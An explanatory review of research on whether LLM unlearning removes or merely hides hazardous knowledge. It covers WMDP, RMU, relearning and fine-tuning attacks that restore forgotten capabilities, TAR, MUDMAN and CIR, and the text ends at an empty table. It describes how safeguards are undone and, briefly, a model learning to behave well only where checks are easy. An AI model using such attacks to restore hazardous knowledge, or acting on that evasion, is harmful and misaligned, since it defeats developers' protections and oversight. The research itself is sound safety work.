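# Filip Sondej's argument that current LLM unlearning hides rather than removes capabilities

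## 2024: unlearning methods and the first tests of whether knowledge is gone

Filip Sondej argues that the usual methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from a language model only hide it. The knowledge stays in the model's weights and resurfaces after brief further training.

Sondej works on unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge or behaviour. The plainest statement of his argument is *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report that Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025. In hundreds of small experiments, they found that further training typically restored the lost capabilities almost at once. They took this as a sign that the capabilities were "not truly removed, but merely hidden", and called the result "consistent with countless prior findings". The findings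 that Sondej's papers cite repeatedly come from only three or four studies, nearly all from 2024, and the strength of the argument depends a good deal on what those studies measured.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. The gradient of the loss measures how quickly, and in which direction, the loss changes as each weight increases. Pretraining repeatedly moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, using a large part of the internet as its text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure briefly on a small, chosen set of texts.

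This process does not record where a particular fact is stored. The fact is spread over weights that are also used for other things, so a developer cannot locate it and delete it. The developer could in principle remove it from the training data and pretrain again, but that is impractical at current scales.

Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous questions. They fine-tune the models on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or the simpler direct preference optimization (DPO). This training rewards refusal but puts no particular pressure on the weights that encode the answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO and RLHF as changing the weights only enough to hide the knowledge. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can then elicit the answer, and even harmless fine-tuning can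 accidentally erode the refusal.

The argument for unlearning is that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. Developers use a forget set, which contains text examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text examples on which its performance should stay the same. Any damage to performance on retain data or ordinary text counts as disruption.

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change what a model does while leaving most of its capabilities intact. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) later showed this for an idealized case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, and a few steps of fine-tuning still undid the effect.

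### WMDP and two ways to unlearn

Unlearning was first developed in response to privacy law, to erase particular records. Removing hazardous knowledge means erasing a whole subject, and researchers had no public benchmark for this until Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

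WMDP uses proxy questions because a public list of truly dangerous ones would itself be a hazard. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms a component of the dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the more dangerous knowledge. A model without the knowledge should score roughly 25%, the same as guessing.

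The most direct way to make a model worse at something is to run training backwards. Gradient Difference, which Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone introduced in 2022, does this on the forget set while training normally on the retain set:

loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

At each step the developer runs the model on a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text, computes the ordinary loss on each, and adjusts the weights to lower α times the retain loss minus the forget loss. If the model gives the right token in a forget text a probability of one half, the forget loss on that token is 0.69. Lowering the probability to 1% raises the forget loss to 4.6, which counts as progress because the forget loss is subtracted. The forget loss has no upper limit, so the method will wreck a model if nothing restrains it. The coefficient α sets how strongly the retain loss counteracts this,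 and with α = 0 the method becomes plain gradient ascent. Because the formula contains only the model's outputs, any change that makes the right token improbable lowers the total loss, whether or not the knowledge behind it is gone.

Li and colleagues took a different route with their own method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model hands to the next. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one fairly early layer, and draws a random vector **u** of length 1, which stays fixed for the whole run. A constant c stretches that vector. The loss then has two parts:

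forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖updated activation − c·**u**‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖updated activation − frozen activation‖²

Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The model's activations stay close to the original's on harmless text but move towards a large, meaningless vector on hazardous text. The later layers cannot process this vector, and the model tends to produce gibberish.

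RMU did well on the benchmark. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that Li and colleagues report before and after unlearning. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

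Some damage to subjects close to the target doesn't show in the MMLU averages. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would score, and on computer security from 65% to 45%. Even so, no other method that Li and colleagues tried came close to this trade-off, and RMU became a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still compares a new method with RMU on WMDP.

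Li and colleagues found evidence both for and against the knowledge being gone. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer directly off the activations, and these did little better than chance. An automated jailbreak search broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version in 2,500. They concluded from the probes that RMU does more than mask information. But they also remarked that a method which alters only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on WMDP recovered. They placed this outside their threat model, because a company that serves its model over the internet can always apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning. This isn't possible once the weights are published, and they offered no defence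 for that case.

The fine-tuning result is also ambiguous. The training text was the forget set itself, so the model could have learned the material again, and the result doesn't show that the knowledge was there all along.

### Recovery from unrelated data

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, largely removed the ambiguity. They fine-tuned the WMDP team's released RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous material. The original model had scored 64.4% on the biology questions and the RMU model 29.9%. Fine-tuning raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, recovering about 92% of the lost accuracy, even though ten passages of related biology cannot contain the answers to a 1,273-question test.

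They ran the same test on a copy of the model that they had trained with DPO to refuse the same kind of question. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. If anything, ordinary refusal training held up slightly better than RMU. This weakens the case for RMU, whose main claimed advantage is that it differs from refusal.

Łucki and colleagues also raised accuracy to 64.7%, level with the original model, by changing the unlearned model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. The knowledge was therefore very likely still in the weights. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had tried a simpler intervention in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024). They argue that RMU floods the model's internal stream of activations with "junk", and that clearing the junk restores a good part of the hazardous knowledge, though not all. They inferred that RMU also has some deeper effect. When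 Łucki and colleagues tested the simpler intervention, accuracy reached 54.2%, about ten points below the result of their own, so at least some of the knowledge that had seemed more deeply removed could still be recovered.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned on general web text, which is further from the subject matter. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. The starting score was below chance because the unlearned model often failed to give an answer. They found similar results for LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, and suggested that both methods teach the model a filter that blocks harmful questions.

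### Deeb and Roger's definition and test

The word "unrelated" is still somewhat imprecise in these experiments, because general biology overlaps with hazardous biology and web text covers many topics. Deeb and Roger (2024) started from a definition and built a test around it in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine that the answer had been 1949, that the training data had reflected this, and that a developer had trained and then unlearned a model in exactly the same way. If the unlearning removes the fact, the final weights in the two histories should not differ in any predictable way. Training involves randomness, so the weights will differ somewhat, but no difference between them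 should give away which year was correct. Formally, let θ be the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the answer, treated as a random variable. Removal means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a question with two equally likely answers it runs from 0 bits, where the weights give no hint, to 1 bit, where they settle the matter. Suppression fails this standard however well the model behaves, since a model that has the date and never states it still has the date in its weights.

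Measuring this quantity directly would mean pretraining many models on altered histories, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts chosen so that knowing all the others doesn't help in guessing any one of them, and split them at random into two sets, T and V. After applying unlearning to all the facts, they fine-tune the model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V. They call this attack Retraining on T (RTT).

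T and V share no content, so training on T cannot teach the model the answers in V. This addresses the objection that relearning merely re-teaches what it seems to recover. However, both sets went through the same unlearning. If the method left the facts in place and taught the model not to produce them, then training it to answer T may also lead it to answer V again. High accuracy on V therefore shows that the information survived, while low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was removed, since a method could in principle hide each fact in a different place.

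Deeb and Roger ran the test on four datasets. Years pairs major twentieth-century events with their dates. Their version of MMLU sorts the subjects into ten categories with little overlap, so that the model can unlearn some and keep others. WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions, leaving out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could already know these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

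The main model was Llama 3 8B. Each dataset was split into five parts of 157 questions, with four parts forming T and one forming V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by impairing the model's handling of one format. Besides RMU and Gradient Difference, they tested a third method, which rewrites every wrong answer option as a plain statement and trains the model on it. For each method, they set the unlearning strength so that accuracy on retain data fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

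They summarize the outcome as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same RTT. On the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% after RTT. The unlearned model then scores 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model is 27.8 points above chance and the original is 35 points above, which means about 79% of the real knowledge came back. On the same assumption, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still show a recovery rate of 42%. Each accuracy also has a sampling error of up to about 5.5 points either way. The result is still poor for methods meant to remove knowledge.

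Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%, which left the model useless for anything else. After RTT, it still did well on the dates it was supposed to have forgotten.

The researchers ran two further experiments to check whether RTT measures what it should. The first tested whether training on T leaks answers to V by running RTT on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The second used a model in which the knowledge was certainly present but hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the weights holding the facts did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%,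 and RTT quickly brought it back to 83%.

### The birthdays that did not come back

The original version of the paper reported that RTT recovered the Random Birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared in the dataset more than once with different birthdays. When they fixed the mistake and reran the experiment, the recovery rate fell below 35% for Gradient Difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU.

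If the original model gets nearly all the birthdays right, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so a rate below 35% means that little or nothing was left to find. RTT's failure here is more informative because it had recovered deliberately hidden birthdays from the layered model. Two quite crude methods seem to have really removed this information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that invented birthdays are easier to remove than the date of a coronation because fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Samyak Jain and colleagues had observed this in other settings. The explanation is plausible because a fact from pretraining appears in many texts and wordings and gradually becomes connected to everything else the model has learned, whereas a fact from a brief fine-tuning run depends on a small, recent change that gradient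 ascent on similar text may largely undo. It would also fit the exception, RMU, which only scrambles activations and doesn't try to reverse the earlier training. But the evidence comes from one dataset, and Deeb and Roger did not test the mechanism.

The correction matters for evaluating unlearning because some benchmarks insert the target knowledge by fine-tuning and then test whether methods can remove it. A method can look robust on these benchmarks but fail on knowledge the model learned in pretraining. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) leaves out two such benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for this reason.

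Deeb and Roger's work also shaped how Sondej tests for removal. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) credit Deeb and Roger with showing the failure of current methods "most explicitly" and use the same design, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%. In the MUDMAN paper, published three months earlier, Sondej and colleagues had proposed the same test to settle whether their own method removed capabilities or only made them harder to recover, but left it for later.

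## June 2025: Sondej's claim that unlearning hides capabilities, and the MUDMAN method

Sondej is an AI safety researcher who also writes about AI welfare and about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported his work on the later CIR paper with Yang. For *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, he and his co-authors spent eight months comparing loss functions, ways of deleting neurons or single weights, edits to a model's activations and many changes to how training computes gradients. Almost every method raised the forget loss, but the effect rarely survived fine-tuning.

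Sondej argues that this pattern arises because ordinary unlearning stops targeting a capability before fully removing it, so more steps would not help. The pattern could also mean that the methods were too weak and needed more steps.

### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the model's output through its layers. The gradient on a weight is the activation that enters the weight multiplied by the gradient that arrives from the layers after it. If either is zero, training doesn't change the weight.

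The hypothesis is that when a circuit (a group of weights) produces an unwanted capability, unlearning quickly makes it dormant, so that it no longer affects the output. Backpropagation then assigns the circuit almost no gradient, so further unlearning barely changes it. Its weights stay largely intact, and fine-tuning only has to reactivate it.

A model with two weights (not Sondej's own example) illustrates how unlearning could hide knowledge rather than remove it. The model's confidence in the right answer is y = g × w, where w holds the knowledge and g is a gate that lets it through. Training starts from w = 5 and g = 1 and proceeds in small steps until y = 0. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so g at first moves five times as fast as w. By the time g reaches 0, w has fallen only to about 4.9. The gradient on w is then zero because g is zero. But fine-tuning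 on the right answer gives g a gradient proportional to 4.9, so the gate soon reopens.

Real circuits are far messier, and the progress report offers the idea only as a hypothesis about why one technique helped. The best support comes from an experiment the report lists among its failed methods. Sondej and his co-authors computed the unlearning gradients once, on the original model, while the unwanted circuits were still active. They then kept applying those stored gradients as the model changed. At first this worked about as well as their best technique, which repeatedly reactivates the circuits. Later it fell behind, apparently because the stored gradients no longer matched the model. This pattern would be expected if the difficulty is locating a dormant circuit, though other explanations would fit too.

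The team also tried cutting out the parts responsible for a capability directly, in case backpropagation only disables capabilities. They deleted neurons that were active on forget text and inactive on retain text, then tried the same with individual weights. Both attempts failed, though deleting weights worked much better than deleting neurons. Backpropagation located the responsible parts more precisely than either method, so the problem doesn't seem to be that it locates them poorly while the circuit is active.

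The other idea was that unlearning masks a capability by strengthening some competing behaviour. To prevent this, the team allowed only updates that made weights smaller, but this didn't produce robust unlearning. This is weaker evidence, since small weights are not the same as missing capabilities. The MUDMAN paper points out that a freshly initialized network has many non-zero weights but no capabilities. The team also ran most of these trials on one tiny model, with one technique at a time, so combinations might do better.

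### TAR and training against simulated attacks

If unlearning stalls because the circuit is dormant, a developer can reactivate the circuit in a copy of the model and compute the unlearning gradient there. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a method of this kind, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to protect models whose weights anyone can download.

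TAR has two stages. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which need not survive fine-tuning. The second stage uses meta-learning, which here means training a model to account for how it will respond to later training. At each step, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how dangerous the attacked copy is, and computes the gradient that would make it less dangerous. The developer then applies this gradient to the weights from before the attack. This shortcut, taken from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), avoids the heavy computation of differentiating through the whole attack. A separate term in the loss preserves performance on retain data.

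The choice of loss for the attacked copy mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the right tokens as improbable as possible, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. A loss that pushes the copy towards giving every token the same probability worked better, and eventually held the attack back at every step.

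They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, each 500 steps long by default. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly before the attacks, the average percentage after them, and the accuracy lost on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | MMLU, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
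| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR withstood these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average, a loss few developers would accept. It was also weaker against some attacks than the averages suggest. Tamirisa and colleagues report that its robustness varied when attackers trained only a small set of added weights or used some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

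### How MUDMAN works

Sondej and colleagues kept the meta-learning and tried to reduce the damage. Their method, MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization), uses two versions of the weights it is allowed to change, one for the main model and one for an adversary that starts as a copy of it. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Run the main model on a batch of retain text. Add the resulting gradient to a running average, and use that average to take a small ordinary training step.
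2. Run the adversary on a batch of forget text and train it to do better, which wakes up whatever unlearning has made dormant.
3. Compute an unlearning gradient on the adversary, using the same forget text.
4. Normalize this gradient by dividing it by its length.
5. Apply Disruption Masking: compare the unlearning gradient with the running retain average, weight by weight, and set it to zero wherever the signs differ.
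6. Use what is left to update the main model.

Every few rounds, MUDMAN replaces the adversary with a new copy of the main model. In the two larger models that the team tested, it changes only the gate projections, the weights in each layer that help decide which neurons are active. Changing other groups of weights hurt general performance too much for what it contributed to unlearning.

For example, if three weights have an unlearning gradient of (2.4, −3.0, 3.2), which has length 5, normalization turns it into (0.48, −0.60, 0.64). If the retain gradients are all positive, raising any of the weights would increase the retain loss, and lowering any would reduce it. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the unlearning step would lower the first and third weights and raise the second. Disruption Masking blocks the change to the second weight, and the update becomes (0.48, 0, 0.64).

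An older technique, A-GEM, compares the gradients as a whole. It adjusts the unlearning gradient so that the complete update has no first-order effect on the retain loss, which still allows a harmful change to one weight if changes to others offset it. Disruption Masking blocks each harmful change separately. A-GEM also helped in the team's trials, but less than Disruption Masking did.

The abstract's description of the surviving updates as all non-disruptive is true only for very small steps and only for the retain text in the running average. Text that the average doesn't represent gets no protection, and a weight that helps in one context and hurts in another can look neutral once the gradients are added up. The team tried stricter masks that counted every harmful context, but these did worse. They also tried updating only the least disruptive weights, up to a chosen percentage. The best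 percentage was near 50, about the share that the simple sign comparison lets through.

The reasoning behind the mask matters more to Sondej's later work than the mask itself. Most methods, including Gradient Difference, damage the model and then use the retain set to repair it. The progress report argues that this is wasteful, because finding good values for the weights cost millions of dollars in pretraining, and a short repair run won't fix everything that unlearning broke. Sondej's team aims to avoid the damage instead, which they call selectivity. In a comment on another researcher's post, Sondej described this as the main takeaway of his research on unlearning and as more fruitful than any other approach he had tried.

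### What the experiments measured

The team tested MUDMAN on three models: Pythia with 14 million parameters, SmolLM with 135 million and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They made each model unlearn either Python code, a harmless stand-in for a broad skill, or Pile-Bio, a collection of biology texts. They then fine-tuned the model on the forget set for a fixed number of steps and measured the forget loss. An automatic search tuned every method's settings over hundreds of trials, so no method lost just because its learning rate was badly chosen.

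Normalization made a large difference. On the smallest model with Python as the target, the forget loss after relearning averaged 4.80 without it and 8.51 with it. Meta-learning and Disruption Masking also helped.

For a test closer to real hazards, the team unlearned Pile-Bio, retrained on Pile-Bio and then measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They used only the Llama model because the other two scored no better than guessing even before unlearning. To keep the comparison fair, they paused unlearning whenever the retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its starting value, and discarded any run in which it rose by more than 0.1. A control model that was retrained without any unlearning scored 43.5%.

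Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. This is a relative improvement, not 40 points of accuracy, because accuracy could fall only 18.5 points from 43.5% before reaching the level of guessing. For example, if TAR had lowered accuracy by 5 points, a 40% larger drop would be 7 points.

Sondej and colleagues compared MUDMAN with a modified version of TAR, which they adapted to their setup and ran without its first stage, the initial safeguard. They also gave every method the same small budget, 480 forward and backward passes in the WMDP experiment. The original TAR ran for 750 steps and trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps, each of which would use 128 passes. The comparison is good evidence that masking and normalization improve on plain meta-learning when compute is scarce, but it provides little evidence about how MUDMAN would compare with the full version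 of TAR on a larger model.

The relearning was also short. In the WMDP experiment it lasted 240 passes, or about 120 training steps, compared with 500 in Tamirisa and colleagues' standard attack. It also used the same kind of text that the model had unlearned. The experiment therefore measures resistance to one short attack and, as the team acknowledged, does not show whether MUDMAN removes anything.

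### Roger's objections to the evidence

Fabien Roger, who devised the RTT test with Aghyad Deeb, replied under the LessWrong post. He liked the list of failures and the focus on results after relearning, but wanted to see accuracy plotted over time to judge whether the team had stopped relearning too early. Sondej agreed to include such plots in the next paper and to adopt the RTT design so that relearning could run until accuracy levelled off.

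Roger also found the WMDP results surprisingly weak. The model's loss on Pile-Bio had risen by 0.3, meaning it gave the right tokens about a quarter less probability than before, and he expected a larger fall in accuracy. Sondej agreed that the drop was "underwhelming". He said that the method was still not selective enough and that Pile-Bio, the forget set, had little overlap with the WMDP questions. With a newer technique and a more targeted forget set, he wrote, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with hardly any damage to performance on general text. That would remove 12 of the 15 percentage points by which the model had beaten random guessing. He added that the drop was very resistant to fine-tuning on independent facts, but did not post that result. The main change in the technique was to remove irrelevant representations (activation patterns that encode concepts unrelated to the target)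 from the activations before computing the gradients.

They disagreed more about meta-learning. Roger saw a broader trend of such methods resisting the attacks they were trained on but being relatively weak against others. For high-stakes uses, where the developer can't know the attack in advance, he had higher hopes for methods that erase a lot of information with random noise, such as Lee and colleagues' distillation method. Sondej replied that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in his experiments, but that he hadn't checked this rigorously. Tamirisa and colleagues did find weak spots in TAR, which supports Roger's view. Sondej also said he was getting good results without any meta-learning.

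### Unlearning tendencies

Sondej works on unlearning mainly to remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, power-seeking, sycophancy and cruelty, rather than dangerous knowledge. The progress report calls removing these tendencies its "holy grail". Sondej and his co-authors consider reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, the main current source of misaligned behaviour. It can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries, so a model that never attempts to cheat on a task is never rewarded for cheating. They therefore want to eradicate bad tendencies before this stage begins. They expect tendencies to be harder than facts to separate from general ability, and concede that some may return.

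Roger questioned whether this is a separate problem. If the aim is a model that never tries anything bad, ordinary refusal training already targets that behaviour. He asked what information unlearning is supposed to remove if the aim is instead a model that cannot relearn bad behaviour. A model can lack knowledge of a date, but it is much less clear what it would have to lack to be unable to deceive, since it must understand deception to read a novel or a news report.

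Sondej answered the first point by ranking three levels of protection, from lowest to highest: behavioural suppression, removal from the weights (which he ranks equally with resistance to low-effort attacks), and resistance to arbitrary fine-tuning. He thought the highest level might be too much to expect for tendencies, so he aimed for the middle one. He considered suppression enough if it were robust, but later changes to a model are likely to disrupt its refusal mechanism, so he would feel safer if the bad material were removed.

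The middle level combines resistance to low-effort attacks with removal of the information, two properties that Deeb and Roger's definition keeps separate. A model can resist these attacks and still contain the information, as may well be true of MUDMAN's models. A model that has lost a fact can also relearn it from a text that states it, so even complete removal doesn't provide the highest level.

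Roger then argued that a developer who can recognize bad behaviour can penalize it directly with reinforcement learning. If the developer can recognize it only in easy cases, they might unlearn it there, but Roger would bet that the model could still learn to behave well where checking is easy and badly where it is hard. He doubted that unlearning would prevent this better than heavy penalties in the easy cases, and thought developers should instead look harder for bad behaviour and fix the training environments that reward it.

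Sondej conceded much of this, agreeing that the model would probably learn such a conditional policy, especially if unlearning removed the obvious misbehaviour while reinforcement learning accidentally rewarded the subtle kind. He had more hope that removing the tendency thoroughly beforehand would carry over to subtle cases, but he was "very unsure" that it would.

He also pointed out that the simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent on the ordinary training loss, amounts to reinforcement learning with a negative reward. In basic reinforcement learning, the update for a text is the reward multiplied by the gradient of the text's log-probability, so a reward of −1 gives the same update as gradient ascent. The remaining difference is that reinforcement learning uses text the model wrote, while unlearning uses a fixed forget set. Sondej concluded that better selectivity could improve both.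 Roger replied that "unlearning" was a misleading name for an algorithm that just trains a model to do less of something, and Sondej accepted that the word might mislead.

Sondej still distinguished between disabling a tendency and removing it. Roger was interested in training that would stop a behaviour from eroding when a developer later trains the model on something unrelated. Sondej suspected that this erosion happens because the bad tendency was only disabled, since a tendency that had been removed would be unlikely to reappear by chance.

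Sondej's evidence on tendencies was limited. In the MUDMAN paper, the team tried to unlearn cruelty, using questions and answers about animal abuse as the forget set. Disruption Masking helped somewhat, but meta-learning made no difference, which is some evidence against the dormant-circuit hypothesis if it is meant to cover tendencies as well as knowledge. The team guessed that cruelty might be "shallow" compared with skills and facts. Two days before one of his replies to Roger, Sondej tried the newer selective technique on a tendency to make threats. It did much less damage to general text than the baseline, but fine-tuning still brought the threats back, only a little more slowly.

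## September 2025 to 2026: Sondej's explanation of why unlearning is reversed

The newer technique that Sondej described to Roger in June 2025 became Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). He and Yang published it that September, along with a new explanation of why unlearning fails. They argue that unlearning mainly damages representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share. An attacker's fine-tuning text relies on the same representations, so training on it repairs them, which also brings back the forgotten facts. This would explain why retraining a model on one set of facts, as in RTT, restores facts outside that set.

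The explanation is compatible with the dormant-circuit hypothesis, since the part that unlearning switches off may well be shared. But the explanation suggests a different remedy, which is to keep shared representations out of the unlearning update.

### Paris and Madrid

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact, but it can also do so by weakening the model's representation of "capital" or its tendency to predict a name after "is". Sondej and Yang computed the update that unlearning this fact would make to Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.84. They conclude that unlearning Paris unlearns Madrid 84% as strongly. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*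 had reported about 75% for Rome, with the guess that the model was mostly forgetting what "capital" means in that context.

The 84% is a prediction from a single gradient computation, as nobody ran the unlearning and then tested the model on Spain. The prediction is also based on similarity of direction, which matches strength of effect exactly only for a small step and gradients of equal length. Still, two updates this similar are unlikely to have very different effects.

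The same comparison gave 54% for the French fact in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and only 4% in Portuguese. The update therefore depends heavily on wording. It would harm the Madrid fact in English far more than the Paris fact in Portuguese, so it damages harmless knowledge and misses much of the knowledge it targets.

There is now more direct evidence that sharing causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on English Wikipedia. For a varying share of the training steps, they confined what the model learned from biology articles to a small reserved group of weights, which left biology less entangled with everything else. They then unlearned biology from all six. For the same rise in forget loss, the best-separated models lost about four times less on other subjects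 under RMU and a form of gradient ascent. Under a third method they lost 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. They also didn't run relearning attacks, so their experiment supports only the first half of Sondej's explanation.

### Forgetting before and after a 0.1% rise in loss

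For the second half, Sondej and Yang rely partly on 50 runs in which they trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget WMDP's cybersecurity facts. They split each run at the point where the retain loss passed 100.1% of its starting value, and ran every fine-tuning attack until it converged. The attacks restored only what the model had forgotten after that point, and in some runs they did not restore all of it.

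Sondej and Yang use this to explain Deeb and Roger's result, saying that the unlearning there was allowed to "disrupt retain loss by 5%". But Deeb and Roger capped the fall in retain *accuracy* at 5%, and loss can rise noticeably without changing which answer a model prefers, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. The loss in those experiments probably did rise by more than 0.1%, and the explanation may be right, but the comparison doesn't show that it is.

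The 50 runs also have limitations. They all used variants of CIR. What a model forgets before the threshold is also what it forgets first, so later forgetting could be fragile for some reason other than the damage.

A later experiment is evidence against a fixed threshold. In the June 2026 paper on RepSelect, the successor to CIR, Sondej and colleagues varied the permitted disruption a hundredfold. As they loosened the limit, the probability that the model gave to the right answers after an attack kept falling, from 7.7% to 0.5%, compared with 16.8% for the original model. With the ordinary methods, this probability stayed above 11% at every setting. The loosest setting badly damaged the RepSelect model, reducing its MMLU accuracy from 71% to 49%, but the model did not relearn more easily. This suggests that the amount of damage matters less than which representations the update changes.

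### CIR and an outside test of it

Disruption Masking, from the MUDMAN paper, filters an update one weight at a time, which Sondej and Yang found too fine-grained. Each weight's gradient is the product of an incoming activation and a gradient from later layers, so a shared pattern in either one affects whole columns or rows of a weight matrix. In the France example, they used the fact about Rome to guess which weights to leave alone, then compared the harm to the fact about Madrid with the useful effect on the rephrased sentence "France's capital is Paris". Filtering whole rows and columns reduced the ratio of harm to benefit from 33% to 5%.

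CIR refines this, because a single row or column usually carries several representations. It works on the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that researchers think store most factual knowledge. For each module, CIR collects the activations and arriving gradients on the forget set and finds their mean and principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then subtracts the mean and the leading components, about 24 for activations and 36 for gradients, and builds the update from what is left. Sondej and Yang assume that a pattern common to many of the texts is probably irrelevant to any particular fact. They pair CIR with a loss, MLP Breaking, which pushes the modules' outputs on forget text away from their original direction.

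They report that CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times more than the best baseline on biology and 30 times more on cybersecurity, while doing a thirtieth of the damage. In the NeurIPS version of the abstract, Sondej and Yang gave the same multiples as 30 and 6. The multiples are unstable because the best baseline, a 2024 method called Circuit Breakers, barely lowered accuracy. Even if CIR had lowered it by 50 points, a multiple of 80 would mean that Circuit Breakers lowered it by about 0.6. The final biology test used a fifth of 112 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by over four points, and a reduction as small as Circuit Breakers' is mostly noise.

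Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, published absolute figures for CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran RTT on Llama-3.1-8B with and without CIR. The table shows accuracy in percent, after unlearning and then after relearning.

| Dataset | Original | RMU | RMU + CIR | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking + CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
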